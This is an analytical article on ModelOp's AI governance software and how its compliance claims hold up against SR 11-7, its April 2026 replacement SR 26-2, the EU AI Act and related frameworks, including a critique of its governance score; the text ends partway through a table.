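# How ModelOp presents its AI governance software as a way to meet SR 11-7, the EU AI Act, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and state laws

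## What does ModelOp sell, and what does it say about compliance?

ModelOp, headquartered in Chicago, sells AI governance software, which large organisations use to record the AI they build, buy or use, send each item through reviews, and keep evidence that the reviews took place. Its main product is ModelOp Center, marketed in 2026 as the Enterprise AI Command Center. ModelOp describes its buyers as mostly large, regulated organisations in finance, insurance, healthcare, manufacturing and government. *Product Information on ModelOp Center*, a listing with customer reviews run by the research and advisory firm Gartner, gives the company's founding year as 2018 and its staff as 11 to 50. Customers pay an annual subscription based on how many models or AI systems they manage with the software.

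ModelOp's product page, *Mission Control for Enterprise AI*, as it stood in July 2026, describes ModelOp Center as a layer that "sits above" a customer's existing tools without replacing them. These tools are the platforms where data scientists build and run models, the IT department's ticketing system, and the software compliance staff use to track obligations. A team that wants to use a new AI system first enters its purpose, data and risks. The software assigns a risk tier according to the customer's own policies, requests approval from security, privacy, legal and other departments, and can block steps that break its rules. After launch, it monitors performance, bias and cost. Controlling live use requires another product, an AI gateway, which intercepts requests to an AI model and applies the policies managed in ModelOp. The software can therefore check only the information that people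 and other systems give it, against policies that someone has chosen.

### The rules ModelOp names

The rules ModelOp cites in its marketing differ a good deal in legal force. SR 11-7, a 2011 Federal Reserve letter, described sound model risk management for the banks the Federal Reserve supervises. It was guidance and did not have the force of law. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced it on 17 April 2026. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is also not enforceable, and the agencies that issued it expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

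The EU AI Act is binding law. The review *Gaps in AI-Compliant Complementary Governance Frameworks' Suitability (for Low-Capacity Actors)* (2025) says the Act distributes obligations among the parties that develop, supply and use AI, in proportion to risk. The NIST AI RMF, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary. State laws bind the AI developers and users they cover. An October 2026 page from the reseller Carahsoft, *The Enterprise AI Command Center for Public Sector AI Delivery*, names the Colorado AI Act and the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) as two state laws that ModelOp covers.

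"Compliance" therefore means different things across the list. A company can violate the EU AI Act, which is a law, but the NIST framework is voluntary, so a company that adopts it and falls short has only missed a standard it set for itself.

### From compliance to delivery

ModelOp has sold its product partly on regulation from the beginning. Its company history describes early work with large banks that wanted to put models into use sooner and enforce regulatory requirements in a way auditors could follow. On 26 October 2021, ModelOp (2021) announced version 2.5 of ModelOp Center, with automated functions to "address" SR 11-7, the European Commission's proposed AI rules, and rules from three US financial regulators. The European proposal was only about six months old, so the software could at most anticipate the final rules. ModelOp made the fairly modest promise that compliance would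 become "faster and easier".

A 2022 e-book from ModelOp has a bolder subtitle, "Control Risk, Enforce Policies and Pass Audits". It describes an auditor asking for a list of every model in the organisation, then for the approvals and training data behind one of them. In this scenario, the software lets staff generate a report at the press of a button instead of sending emails and merging spreadsheets. The software could plausibly help a company produce its records faster, but an auditor may still find problems in them.

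The EU AI Act became the new focus of ModelOp's message. The European Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council followed on 21 May, according to ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors. Eight days after the Parliament's vote, ModelOp's *The EU AI Act is Approved* (2024) introduced Minimum Viable Governance (MVG), a starting programme consisting of an inventory, light controls and reporting. The full title includes a question about the minimum that global enterprises "need to comply with regulatory requirements". The post itself is more cautious, describing MVG as "just enough governance" for companies starting to use AI and advising them to add more comprehensive controls later. It also groups the EU AI Act with SR 11-7 and Texas House Bill 2060, a 2023 law on AI in state agencies, on the ground that governance under any of them starts with an inventory.

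Later that year the company was somewhat less cautious. It scheduled a 30-minute webinar for 23 October 2024, *The Minimum Viable Governance Approach to Complying with the EU AI Act*, which offered tools for "quickly and effectively complying" with the Act, including its February 2025 deadline on prohibited systems. In August 2025 ModelOp announced a partnership with Angularis.ai, a services firm, and cited pressure on customers from SR 11-7, the NIST framework and the EU AI Act. The announcement assigned Angularis the work of "implementation, optimization, and regulatory translation". The translation matters because someone has to decide what a law requires of a particular system before software can check for it.

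In December 2025 ModelOp (2025) was still calling itself the "definitive AI governance platform", but by mid-2026 its emphasis had moved. The July product page opens with a promise to bring AI into production ten times faster. Further down, as one of several features, it says customers can map controls to the EU AI Act, the NIST AI RMF, "OCC SR 11-7 (SR 26-2)" and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. ModelOp's *A Visionary in AI Governance, Built for Industrialized AI Delivery* (2026), a blog post of 22 June, lists governance as just the first of three obstacles to using AI at scale, followed by coping with changes to the AI models that a company's systems depend on and enforcing policy while those systems run.

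ModelOp still promotes its software for compliance, but this is now one of six pitches, each for a different group of staff. Its November 2026 homepage offers risk and legal teams audit-ready evidence "mapped to every regulation and policy", a broader claim than any in the 2021 release.

### "Become compliant" and "stay compliant"

ModelOp's strongest wording on compliance is in its *AI Governance for Legal, Risk, & Compliance Leaders*, as the page stood in August 2026. In answer to a question about how the software ensures compliance, ModelOp says the software comes with templates for "many common regulatory requirements", such as SR 11-7, the Dodd-Frank Act (the US financial reform law of 2010), the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and the EU AI Act. It says that it updates the templates regularly "as policies change and new regulations are enacted", and that the software can also enforce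 requirements on documentation, testing, monitoring, peer review and approvals. ModelOp concludes that together these features and updates enable customers to quickly "become compliant" and easily "stay compliant".

A buyer could confirm that the templates exist by asking for a demonstration. ModelOp's *AI Governance for Financial Services*, which included the same answer in October 2025, gives the number of ready-made templates as more than 25. The promise of updates is harder to judge, because neither page has a schedule or a record of past changes. The August page still listed only SR 11-7, four months after it was replaced, although the July product page listed both SR 11-7 and its replacement. The August page was out of date, but the template itself may not have been.

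Whether a customer becomes compliant depends on which rules apply to it, what its AI systems do, and whether its tests and reviews are any good. A template can require a bias test and record that someone uploaded one, but that record doesn't show whether the test was any good. Elsewhere on the financial services page, ModelOp says its software "helps" firms adhere to requirements and produces reports to "support compliance attestation". This softer wording fits the product as described much better than the stronger claim about compliance.

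ModelOp also wrote on the same page that firms doing business in the US "must follow" SR 11-7. This is an overstatement, because the letter was guidance for banking organisations, and most firms doing business in the US are not banks.

ModelOp's August page for legal and compliance leaders had three questions. Two of them, on features for managing risk and on privacy, had only the answer "Response coming soon".

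### The performance figures

ModelOp's figures are mostly about time and cost. In the subheading of its 2021 release, ModelOp claimed that the software cuts "data science and model validation cost and effort by 30%", but in the body it claimed that the software automates "up to 30 percent" of the effort of documenting models. These claims differ because documentation is only part of validation, which also involves testing a model and questioning its design. If documentation took half of the total effort, automating up to 30% of it would save at most 15% overall. The 2022 e-book has a third version, a 20–30% reduction in the workload of validation and governance. ModelOp published these figures without explaining its method or giving the number of customers, the baseline or the measurement period.

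The 2026 figures are larger. On 2 June ModelOp (2026) launched its AI Delivery Engine, a framework that lets customers add AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) to the review process, where they help with intake, risk analysis, testing and documentation. In the headline, ModelOp promised delivery ten times faster with no extra staff, and in the text it promised "100% policy adherence". It again didn't explain how it got the numbers. ModelOp wrote that customers had already gone from "over a year to weeks" and could now go from weeks to days. Since the engine had only launched that day, the second step reads as a forecast, and ModelOp named no customer who had achieved it.

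At least one customer supports the first step. In March 2026 a vice president of engineering at a large financial company, not a bank, wrote in a review on Gartner's site that moving models to production "used to take up to a year" and had come down to weeks. ModelOp has the same sentence on its homepage. A fall from a year to five weeks would be about tenfold, but this is one person's recollection of the slowest cases, and the reviewer wrote "up to a year" rather than "over a year". Gartner lists only three other ratings, from 2018 and 2021. Three of the four ratings are five stars and one is four, yet all four reviewers mention effort in getting the software running. The 2026 reviewer found that connecting it to the company's existing tools took longer than expected.

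The 100% figure seems the most closely related to compliance, but it is the hardest to interpret because ModelOp does not define it. It could mean that every system the software lets through has passed its required checks, which would be almost automatically true if the software stops every system that fails one. That figure would leave out AI that nobody registered, and it would measure adherence to the policies in the software, which may or may not match the law.

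The November homepage repeats both numbers and adds $20 million in "savings over status quo", but gives no customer or method for the $20 million. Buyers can estimate the software's value with ModelOp's calculators, but these estimates are not measured results.

### What the Gartner placing measures

On 22 June 2026 ModelOp (2026) announced that Gartner had named it a Visionary in the Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms, a chart that compares vendors in that market. According to Gartner's *FAQ*, analysts score vendors on 15 weighted criteria. Seven cover "Ability to Execute", including the product, pricing, financial viability and customer experience, and eight cover "Completeness of Vision", including market understanding, sales strategy and innovation. Visionaries share Gartner's view of where the market is going, but their ability to deliver is "less proven", which Gartner says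 is typical of growing markets. On another page, Gartner writes that Visionaries "do not yet execute well".

Gartner's chart covers 13 vendors. OneTrust, a competitor that is also a Visionary, describes IBM as the leader and ModelOp as one of five Visionaries. None of Gartner's listed criteria measures whether a vendor's customers met their legal obligations.

Gartner's companion report, *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), compares the same market on 13 functions, including compliance risk management, evidence collection and audit trails, and scores vendors for four uses. ModelOp reports that it tied with IBM for the top score in governing AI agents, 3.97 out of 5. Carahsoft's page describes ModelOp's score as "the highest among all vendors" and does not mention IBM. ModelOp's blog post also places it in the top three for "AI Risk and Compliance" but does not give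 the score. These results are better evidence than the Visionary label that the software has the functions a compliance team would want, but they are still opinions about software, and Gartner includes a notice that it does not give legal advice.

### What named customers report

ModelOp's homepage shows the logos of Prudential, Procter & Gamble, the drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb and FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerages. Few of its customers have described results in public. The longest-standing example is the investment company Fidelity, the subject of a Gartner case study in October 2022. In ModelOp's *Case Study Reveals Significant Gains from Model Operations Platform and Organizational Alignment* (2022), co-founder Stu Bailey credited Fidelity with "significant, tangible results", but the release gives no figures. ModelOp's *AI Model Operations at Scale for Fidelity Investments*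 quotes Fidelity's aim to monitor hundreds of models in production. The quotation describes a goal rather than a result, and it refers to Fidelity's "AI orchestration platforms" without naming ModelOp.

ModelOp's claims about the insurer Prudential are more concrete. *Achieving AI ROI Through Governance* (2025), which introduces a conference talk with Omodunni Ayodele, the head of Prudential's responsible AI programme, reports that Prudential cut a risk-rating process from two weeks to one day. Risk rating determines how much scrutiny a system gets. The same page also claims a broader and larger time saving, with "risk reviews" cut "from weeks to hours", and ModelOp repeated that version in its summary of the year. According to the financial services page, a third customer, RBC Capital Markets, the investment banking arm of Royal Bank of Canada, halved its time to market for AI used in bond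 trading.

All of these results concern speed. In its published accounts of Fidelity, Prudential and RBC, ModelOp does not report how any regulatory examination or audit turned out. US supervisors treat examination findings as confidential, so a bank could not advertise a good one. But a customer would be free to describe a good result from its own internal audit or from an outside review that it commissioned.

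## What is Minimum Viable Governance, and how does the software carry it out?

MVG takes its name from the minimum viable product, a first version with just enough features to learn from customers. In its March 2024 post, ModelOp applied the idea to companies still working out where AI is worth most to them. The post listed what a company needs and which mistakes to avoid for each of MVG's three parts: inventory, light controls and reporting. ModelOp Center has features for all three.

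ModelOp describes these features in most detail in its public documentation for version 3.3, which dates from 2024. Its *Automation & Orchestration* product page still listed 3.3 as the newest version in February 2026.

### The inventory

ModelOp recommends recording eight kinds of information about each AI system. The record describes the system, its scope and its limitations. It lists four owners, one each for the business, the model, IT, and legal or compliance. It includes ratings of the system's materiality, complexity and exposure, along with its EU AI Act risk category, from unacceptable to low. It also covers the system's data (including any personal or health information), technical assets such as source code, design and review documents, approvals, and known risks with a plan for reducing each one.

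In the software, customers split this record into a "use case", the business problem, and one or more "implementations", the technical solutions to it. ModelOp gives the example of fraud detection, which a company could do with written rules or with a neural network. Each implementation has its own code, test data and results. The software also saves versions of an implementation, which ModelOp calls snapshots, and customers can require separate approvals for each one. This matters because approval of last year's fraud model is little evidence that a version retrained since then is acceptable.

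The software can import some of this information from the places where developers keep code and build models. For a vendor's model, staff create the record themselves. Customers can also add forms with their own questions.

ModelOp includes vendors' AI because a company can be responsible for harm it causes with a system it bought. It cites World Health Organization guidance that, in ModelOp's summary, holds healthcare providers accountable if they cause harm by using an AI tool in an inappropriate setting. Its examples of vendors' AI are ChatGPT, Amazon's Bedrock service, and AI inside other products, such as Salesforce's sales software and Epic's health records.

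There is good reason to list bought systems in the inventory, but their records will usually be thinner. The buyer often has no source code or training data to enter, so ModelOp asks for an endpoint (the address where the company's software reaches the model) or some information about the wider product. On a panel ModelOp published as *Minimum Viable Governance*, Jodi Blomberg, vice president of data science at Cox Automotive, pointed out that buyers may not know whether a vendor trained its model on Reddit or *The New York Times*. In that case, the inventory can only record that the information is missing.

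An inventory also leaves out any system that nobody has registered. In November 2026, ModelOp advertised a discovery feature on its *Enterprise AI Command Center* product page that "continuously finds" unregistered chatbots, agents and connected tools. The page didn't give a detection rate, so a buyer would need to test the feature on a network where the buyer already knows what is running.

### Light controls

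The second part of MVG is a set of required steps. ModelOp says they are needed because "you can't let the students grade their own papers", although it also says that employees often just don't know the policy. ModelOp suggests checking that the inventory record is complete, that the company can trace the system's data and technical assets, that nobody has tampered with anything, and that the documents and independent approvals are in place. It also suggests a plan for reducing each known risk, a fallback plan in case the AI goes wrong, and more scrutiny for riskier systems.

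ModelOp Center runs these steps as workflows. A customer draws each workflow as a flowchart in Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN), a standard notation that software can execute. ModelOp runs the workflow on Camunda, another company's workflow engine. An event such as a new registration, a date or the arrival of new data starts the workflow. A "user task" pauses it until a person finishes a review or gives an approval. Other steps start tests, run short scripts or open tickets in Jira or ServiceNow, two programs that companies use to assign and track work. A "gateway" determines the next step based on information such as the test results.

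In the *Example Workflows* pages of ModelOp's documentation, when someone registers a use case, the software opens a Jira ticket for business approval, then one for assigning a risk level, then one asking for an implementation. It then starts a second workflow, which depends on the type of model. For a vendor's model, this workflow begins with a ticket for "PIA approval" (presumably a privacy impact assessment). The software then checks that the record includes a document labelled as model documentation, and opens a ticket for an independent risk review and another for approval to deploy. When someone marks the last ticket "Done", the software puts the model into production.

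The documentation check in this example only confirms that a file exists. A sales brochure with the right label would pass unless the risk reviewer opened it and objected. The example also sends every vendor model through the same steps, whatever its risk level. MVG calls for lighter and heavier tracks, which a customer could create by adding a gateway that routes models by risk tier, but someone would have to decide what belongs on each track.

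The annual review workflow is more automated. It finds models in production whose snapshot is within 30 days of its expiry date, confirms that the data for the tests is available, and runs a standard set of risk tests. If a test fails to run, it opens a ticket with the error message. Otherwise, it sends a document with the results to a reviewer, then to a senior analyst for final approval. If the analyst approves, ModelOp records the date and the analyst's details and updates the expiry date.

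In this example, people decide whether the results are good enough. The software prompts them to do the review every year and records their decision, which is useful because annual reviews are easy to forget when a bank has several hundred models. But the workflow moves on when a ticket's status changes, regardless of how carefully the reviewer read the document. If the senior analyst rejects the model, the software records "Annual Model Review: Rejected". The example has no step that takes the model out of use, so a customer would have to add one or rely on staff to do it.

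A reviewer's independence also depends on the customer. ModelOp Center can send a review to a particular person or role, but the customer decides who that is and whether they have the standing to provide what US bank supervisors call "effective challenge".

Customers can start from the regulatory templates behind ModelOp's "become compliant" claim instead of designing all this from scratch. ModelOp says the software matches each use case to the right controls by risk tier, geography and model type. The company also lists eleven kinds of approval that one workflow can collect, which is a lot for controls meant to be light. A company starting with MVG would presumably switch off most of these approvals for low-risk systems.

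### Reports for auditors and boards

The third part of MVG is reporting. ModelOp says boards ask what the company is doing with AI and how it is protecting itself. The company can answer both questions with reports that list systems by risk tier, location and owner, show the most serious risks, and include a score for comparing systems.

The software can generate a report for auditors on one snapshot of one model. The user picks the snapshot, presses "Run Report" and can then download the result as a PDF. ModelOp's documentation page *Model Governance* lists the contents: the model's details, high-severity tickets, test results, documents, technical assets, deployments and the workflows that ran. The report would save a good deal of searching through emails. However, it includes only high-severity tickets, so an auditor checking whether staff had rated a problem too low would also need to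 look at the original tickets.

ModelOp offers the governance score to boards and executives. In a ModelOp podcast (2024), Dave Trier, the company's vice president of product, described the score as an "apples to apples" comparison that people who don't work with AI every day can understand.

### How the governance score works

ModelOp's *Governance Score Administration*, as the page stood in November 2024, explains the calculation. The score draws on four kinds of information:

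- required facts about the system, such as its purpose and method
- technical assets, such as source code and configuration files
- evidence, such as test results and documents
- other controls, such as approvals and attestations (signed statements that someone did something)

The software first selects the rules that apply. Some rules are for a model that people are still working on and others are for a saved snapshot. An administrator can include or exclude rules for particular types of model, and the software can generate more from the form that the customer attaches to a model. It then checks every selected rule against the system's record in its database. Each rule passes or fails, with no partial credit, and the score is the percentage that passed:

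Governance score = 100 × (rules passed ÷ rules applied)

For a model in production, the software combines the results for the use case, the implementation and the snapshot into one score. ModelOp describes this as "straight linear completion" of the required controls, which seems to mean that every rule counts equally.

Suppose a bank has two AI systems, and 20 rules apply to each. A credit-scoring model that helps decide who gets a loan fails only the rule requiring approval from the independent validation team. A generative assistant that summarises policy documents for loan officers fails only a rule requiring a description, because someone left the field blank. Both systems pass 19 of their 20 rules, so both score 95%.

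The second problem takes a minute to fix. The first could mean that nobody outside the development team has checked whether the credit model works, even though the model may already be turning people down for loans. A manager who clicks on the score will see which rule failed, but a board member who sees only a chart of scores will not.

The number of rules also affects the score. If the bank adds 20 rules about paperwork and the credit model passes them all, its score rises to 39 out of 40, or 97.5%, although it still has no validation approval. Deleting the validation rule from the original 20 would raise the score to 100%, because the model passes the other 19.

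ModelOp says in its documentation that a model with a score of 100% is "fully compliant with all applicable governance policies". The applicable policies are the rules the software selected, which the customer can extend or replace. A score of 100% therefore means that the record satisfies the customer's configured policy, even if that policy leaves out something the law requires.

Trier was fairly clear about this in the podcast, where he said the score is "configurable to your specific policy". He was less precise in *V3.3 Release Notes*, which introduced the feature. There he wrote that the score helps "ensure continuous adherence to governance and regulatory policies", which a reader could easily take as a statement about the law.

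He also said in the podcast that the software comes with scoring criteria based on the NIST AI RMF and SR 11-7, which get a customer "around 70% to 80% of the way there". He was talking about setting up the score rather than complying with the rules, and he didn't say how ModelOp arrived at that range. In the documentation, the four default scoring templates are for use cases, models from Amazon's SageMaker platform, vendor models and everything else. The templates may well contain checks taken from the NIST framework or SR 11-7, but ModelOp organises them by kind of system, and the documentation doesn't link each check to a passage in a rule. A compliance team would need those links to find the missing 20% to 30%.

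The scores are also less comparable than Trier suggested, because different types of model can have different rules. A vendor model with ten rules loses ten points for failing one, while an in-house model with 40 rules loses two and a half.

ModelOp may have changed the calculation since 2024, but there is little sign that it has. In November 2025 it still described the same four kinds of information and the same list of passes and failures, though it did not repeat the formula. Trier's *V3.3.1 Release Notes* describes the release after 3.3 as maintenance.

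The score is still a reasonable measure of how much of the required paperwork is finished, and the list of failed rules is a good to-do list. A bank can also build a workflow that blocks any credit model without a validation approval from being deployed, whatever its score. That would address the danger in the example much better than raising the target for the average.

### Does a company need to buy software to start?

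ModelOp argues that companies can't do this with spreadsheets or tools they build themselves. It says AI systems are too varied for a home-made inventory, and too many teams use AI for anyone to keep track by hand. It says the inventories in data scientists' platforms don't solve the problem either, because those platforms are for building models and often leave out vendors' AI. According to ModelOp, companies that build their own controls find "after millions and years in investment" that they can't keep pace with new rules and technology. It advises companies to "choose a vendor".

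ModelOp sells this software, and its post doesn't name a company that tried the alternatives and failed. The argument is most convincing for ModelOp's usual customers. A bank with hundreds of models, dozens of teams and regular examinations probably needs something better than a shared spreadsheet, if only to show who approved what and when. The argument is much weaker for a company with 15 AI systems and one person in charge of them.

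Blomberg, one of ModelOp's own guests on the panel, set a lower bar. She said the minimum is a list of the models in production, "even if that's tracked in an Excel sheet", and a way of ranking their risks. Her team was monitoring about 120 traditional models at the time, though she described her company's business as largely unregulated. Agus Sudjianto, a former head of model risk management at Wells Fargo who had moved to the AI company H2O.ai, put accountability first, which a company can assign without buying anything. He said a bank needs someone who answers for its models and reports to the chief risk officer or the board, because that independence is crucial for unbiased decisions.

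Another worry about MVG is that a company might adopt the minimum and stop there. ModelOp says fuller controls should follow, and in a podcast summary, ModelOp (2025) advises companies to start small, iterate and not wait. This is sensible, since a company can't do much else until it has a list of its AI systems. But ModelOp doesn't say how a company would know that it has outgrown the minimum.

### MIT's framework with the same name

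In March 2026, Van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet, researchers working with MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR), published a different framework under the same name. *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI* defines the term as the least governance that manages risk effectively while still letting an organisation find and take opportunities. The briefing doesn't mention ModelOp and is not evidence for its product.

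Their main case is a global financial company they call FinCo, where they interviewed 17 leaders in 2025. After employees began using generative AI without permission in late 2022, FinCo wrote principles for responsible use and spent nearly a year on a company-wide policy that involved hundreds of people. It set up regional committees to review low- and medium-risk proposals monthly and a corporate committee to review high-risk proposals quarterly. It also built FinGPT, a secure internal tool for experimenting with approved language models.

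A year later, innovation had "ground to a halt". The policy was out of date by the time it was finished, and a low-risk prototype with no sensitive data took six months to get approval. Employees needed permission from the legal team and a committee just to use FinGPT, which FinCo had designed to be safe to experiment with. Many gave up and went back to unapproved tools. Unauthorised use became more widespread than before, and the board ordered a redesign.

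From this case and earlier research, van der Meulen and colleagues draw four characteristics of good governance:

- **Structurally agile:** the organisation can add, change or retire rules and committees as conditions change, and low-risk proposals don't wait in the same queue as high-risk ones.
- **Trustworthy by design:** the tools have safeguards and logs built in, so staff need fewer permissions in advance.
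- **Integrated end-to-end:** risk, legal, procurement and other teams work as one system, without separate assessments.
- **Opportunity-sensitive:** reviewers count the cost of delay as well as the risk of going ahead.

ModelOp's software could help with some of this. A single workflow would spare teams the separate assessments that FinCo's departments ran, and the software records how long approvals take, which is one of the measures the researchers recommend. But FinCo already used risk ratings to decide where each proposal went, and proposals still got stuck because the committees met monthly or quarterly. Software that opened a ticket for the next quarterly meeting would have recorded the delay better without shortening it. FinCo needed to change who had authority so that low-risk projects could skip the committee.

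ModelOp also treats the minimum as a starting point for adding controls, while van der Meulen and colleagues treat it as something to keep aiming for, which includes removing controls that no longer help. They describe a ceiling, above which governance holds back innovation more than it reduces risk, and a floor, below which it leaves the organisation exposed to unacceptable risk. Growing unauthorised use and slower decisions are signs of too much governance, while more incidents or gaps in the audit trail are signs of too little. Watching for these signs would help a company judge when to move beyond ModelOp's minimum and when to cut back.

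The evidence for the MIT framework is limited too. FinCo shows how thorough governance can fail, but the briefing's account ends with the board's order and gives no results from the redesign. The more encouraging examples come from other organisations, including a financial company that put a risk officer in its data platform team and then passed a full audit with no findings. The researchers also report that organisations with well-developed "minimum viable policy" practices halved the time they took over complex decisions, but that figure comes from earlier work on a narrower idea. CISR's funders include Collibra, which sells data and AI governance software, and the consultancy PwC, so it isn't entirely independent of the market either.

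## Do the claims still fit the guidance for US banks?

Large banks were among ModelOp's first customers. For 15 years, SR 11-7 was the banking industry's "operating manual" for model risk, according to the consulting firm CRA in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7 in 2011 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. In April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with a shorter, looser text that leaves out the kinds of AI ModelOp now advertises most.

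### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

The guide to SR 11-7 on ModelOp's website summarises the old guidance fairly well. Models can cause trouble because they contain errors, or because people use a sound model for something it wasn't built to do. In SR 11-7, regulators therefore asked banks for good practice in model development, validation and governance.

Developers had to document a model's purpose, its theory and the alternatives they had considered. They also had to show that the data suited the model, and test it before and after release. Validators had to assess whether the design made sense, monitor the model in use, and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. Senior managers had to set policies, assign responsibilities and keep an inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired. The documentation had to let someone unfamiliar with the model understand how it worked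 and where it might fail.

SR 11-7 also asked for "effective challenge", meaning that competent people should examine a model critically and get it changed where necessary. The law firm Orrick writes in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that this depended on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. For example, a validator has little incentive to object if their bonus depends on launching the model, and no influence if the head of lending can ignore them.

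Much of this work is record-keeping, and Orrick says the guidance led banks to invest heavily in regular validation cycles and documentation standards. ModelOp Center's inventory, scheduled reviews and approval records suited these needs well.

The law firm Davis Polk adds that examiners long treated the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law. Many banks probably felt they had to follow it.

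### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve's threshold for SR 26-2 is $30 billion, and Orrick gives the old one as $1 billion. The new guidance can still be relevant to a smaller bank that relies on many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking.

The definition of a model is also narrower. A model now has to be a "complex" quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. This excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules without any such theory behind it. In fraud detection, which ModelOp uses as an example, a neural network is probably a model under SR 26-2, but a list of written rules probably isn't. CRA thinks the definition may also exclude some common machine-learning techniques, such as the clustering methods that banks use to sort customers into groups.

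For the models that remain, the guidance ties the amount of oversight to materiality, which depends on the model's exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, measured, for example, by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose matters because a model that helps manage financial risk generally counts as riskier than one that doesn't. The bank then considers materiality together with the model's inherent risk, which depends on its complexity, assumptions and data. For an immaterial model, it may be enough to identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

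The biggest change for a company selling compliance is the statement that failing to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Under a footnote, however, supervisors can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

So ModelOp's promise that customers will "become compliant" doesn't fit SR 26-2 well. The evidence a bank keeps in the software could still be valuable if a supervisor called the bank's practices unsafe.

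### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving", but other AI models remain covered. The agencies say a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for anything the guidance leaves out. According to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said on 1 May that she expected other risk-management and governance practices to support the use of the excluded AI.

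The agencies said in April that they would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Davis Polk reported that they had promised it "in the near future". In July, CRA still described it as planned, and there is no sign that the agencies had issued it by early December 2026. The request would only collect comments, so any guidance would come later.

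Supervisors have meanwhile been looking at how banks use AI. In June, The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said regulators were asking banks how they used AI but not yet telling them what to do. In September, the umbrella group for state bank supervisors published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use when reviewing AI, as Pape reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

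On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners on "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. The OCC says the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems, because its version of SR 26-2 already covers the rest. The OCC suggests rating a system's risk by the consequences of failure, how much authority it has and how closely people oversee it. By this standard, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

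The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), says the OCC's framework doesn't create enforceable standards or new expectations for banks. But the framework shows what examiners may look at, including a complete inventory and approvals at important stages of a system's life. ModelOp sells software for both, so the framework supports its pitch on generative AI better than SR 26-2 does.

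### The credit model and the assistant

SR 26-2 covers only one of the two systems from the earlier example, although both had the same governance score. If their bank has more than $30 billion in assets, the credit-scoring model clearly falls within the guidance, because it turns applicants' data into an estimate of whether they will repay. It is also likely to be material, since it affects a large loan portfolio and helps the bank manage credit risk. The OCC withdrew its separate 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models in April, so a national bank now has to rely on the general text.

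The credit model was missing approval from the validation team. SR 26-2 says validation generally happens before a model's first use, but allows exceptions for reasons such as an urgent business need. In such cases the bank should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider controls, such as limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. If the bank forgot the validation, it would not face criticism just for departing from SR 26-2, but it could face action if supervisors decided that using an unvalidated model for lending was unsafe, or if the model's decisions broke the law.

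The generative assistant, which summarises policy documents for loan officers, is outside SR 26-2. It could still do harm if it leaves an exception out of a summary of the lending policy, because an officer might then turn down someone who qualifies for a loan. The bank has to decide for itself how to manage that risk. It might test the assistant on questions with known answers and require officers to check the original policy before refusing anyone.

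The distinction becomes less clear if the bank later builds an agent that calls the credit model and sends the decision to the applicant. CRA notes that agentic systems often contain traditional models. The guidance would still cover the credit model but not the agent, although an error in either could keep someone from getting a loan.

### ModelOp's pages since the change

ModelOp has not consistently kept its public pages up to date with the guidance. On 26 July 2026, its guide to SR 11-7 still presented the letter as current, more than three months after the agencies had replaced it. The guide also calls the letter "Supervisory Regulation 11-7" and "the regulation", but SR 11-7 was guidance, and SR stands for "Supervision and Regulation", the Federal Reserve division that issues these letters.

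The guide also gives the old, broader definition of a model, which included methods based on mathematical theories. A bank that used this definition to build an inventory would include some items that SR 26-2 no longer counts as models. Validating all of them in full would waste effort but do little other harm. The guide ends by describing its contents as the steps "required to achieve compliance with SR 11-7" and recommending Minimum Viable Governance.

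ModelOp's product page of the same date shows that someone at the company knew about the new guidance, but its label, "OCC SR 11-7 (SR 26-2)", is muddled. SR numbers are the Federal Reserve's, while the OCC issued the old guidance as Bulletin 2011-12 and the new guidance as Bulletin 2026-13. The brackets also make SR 26-2 look like another name for SR 11-7 rather than its replacement.

A more serious problem is that ModelOp offers to enforce the frameworks on its list "across every AI system, including LLM-based and agentic ones". SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, and most generative AI is built on large language models (LLMs). A bank can still apply the same controls to its assistant, and this may be a good idea, but it would then be enforcing its own policy. A report that presented those controls as requirements of SR 26-2 would be wrong.

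The newest of these pages, ModelOp's *Enforceable AI Governance That Scales*, is no more up to date. As it stood on 16 November 2026, it lists "OCC SR 11-7" and doesn't mention SR 26-2. It may be an old page that nobody took down, since it still advertises version 3.3 of ModelOp Center as the newest, but a compliance officer who finds it can't easily tell whether it is outdated.

ModelOp promises to update the templates inside its product when rules change, but its public pages don't show whether it has done so. A buyer can find out by asking ModelOp to register a generative assistant in a demonstration and show which controls the SR 26-2 template applies to it. The buyer could also ask how the template treats an immaterial model and whether the template still uses the 2011 definition.

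### What the software can supply and what it can't

Even a perfectly updated template would cover only part of what SR 26-2 describes, because people at the bank have to make most of the important judgements.

| Part of the guidance | What the software can supply | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A record of each model, its owner and its use | Decide what counts as a model and how material it is |
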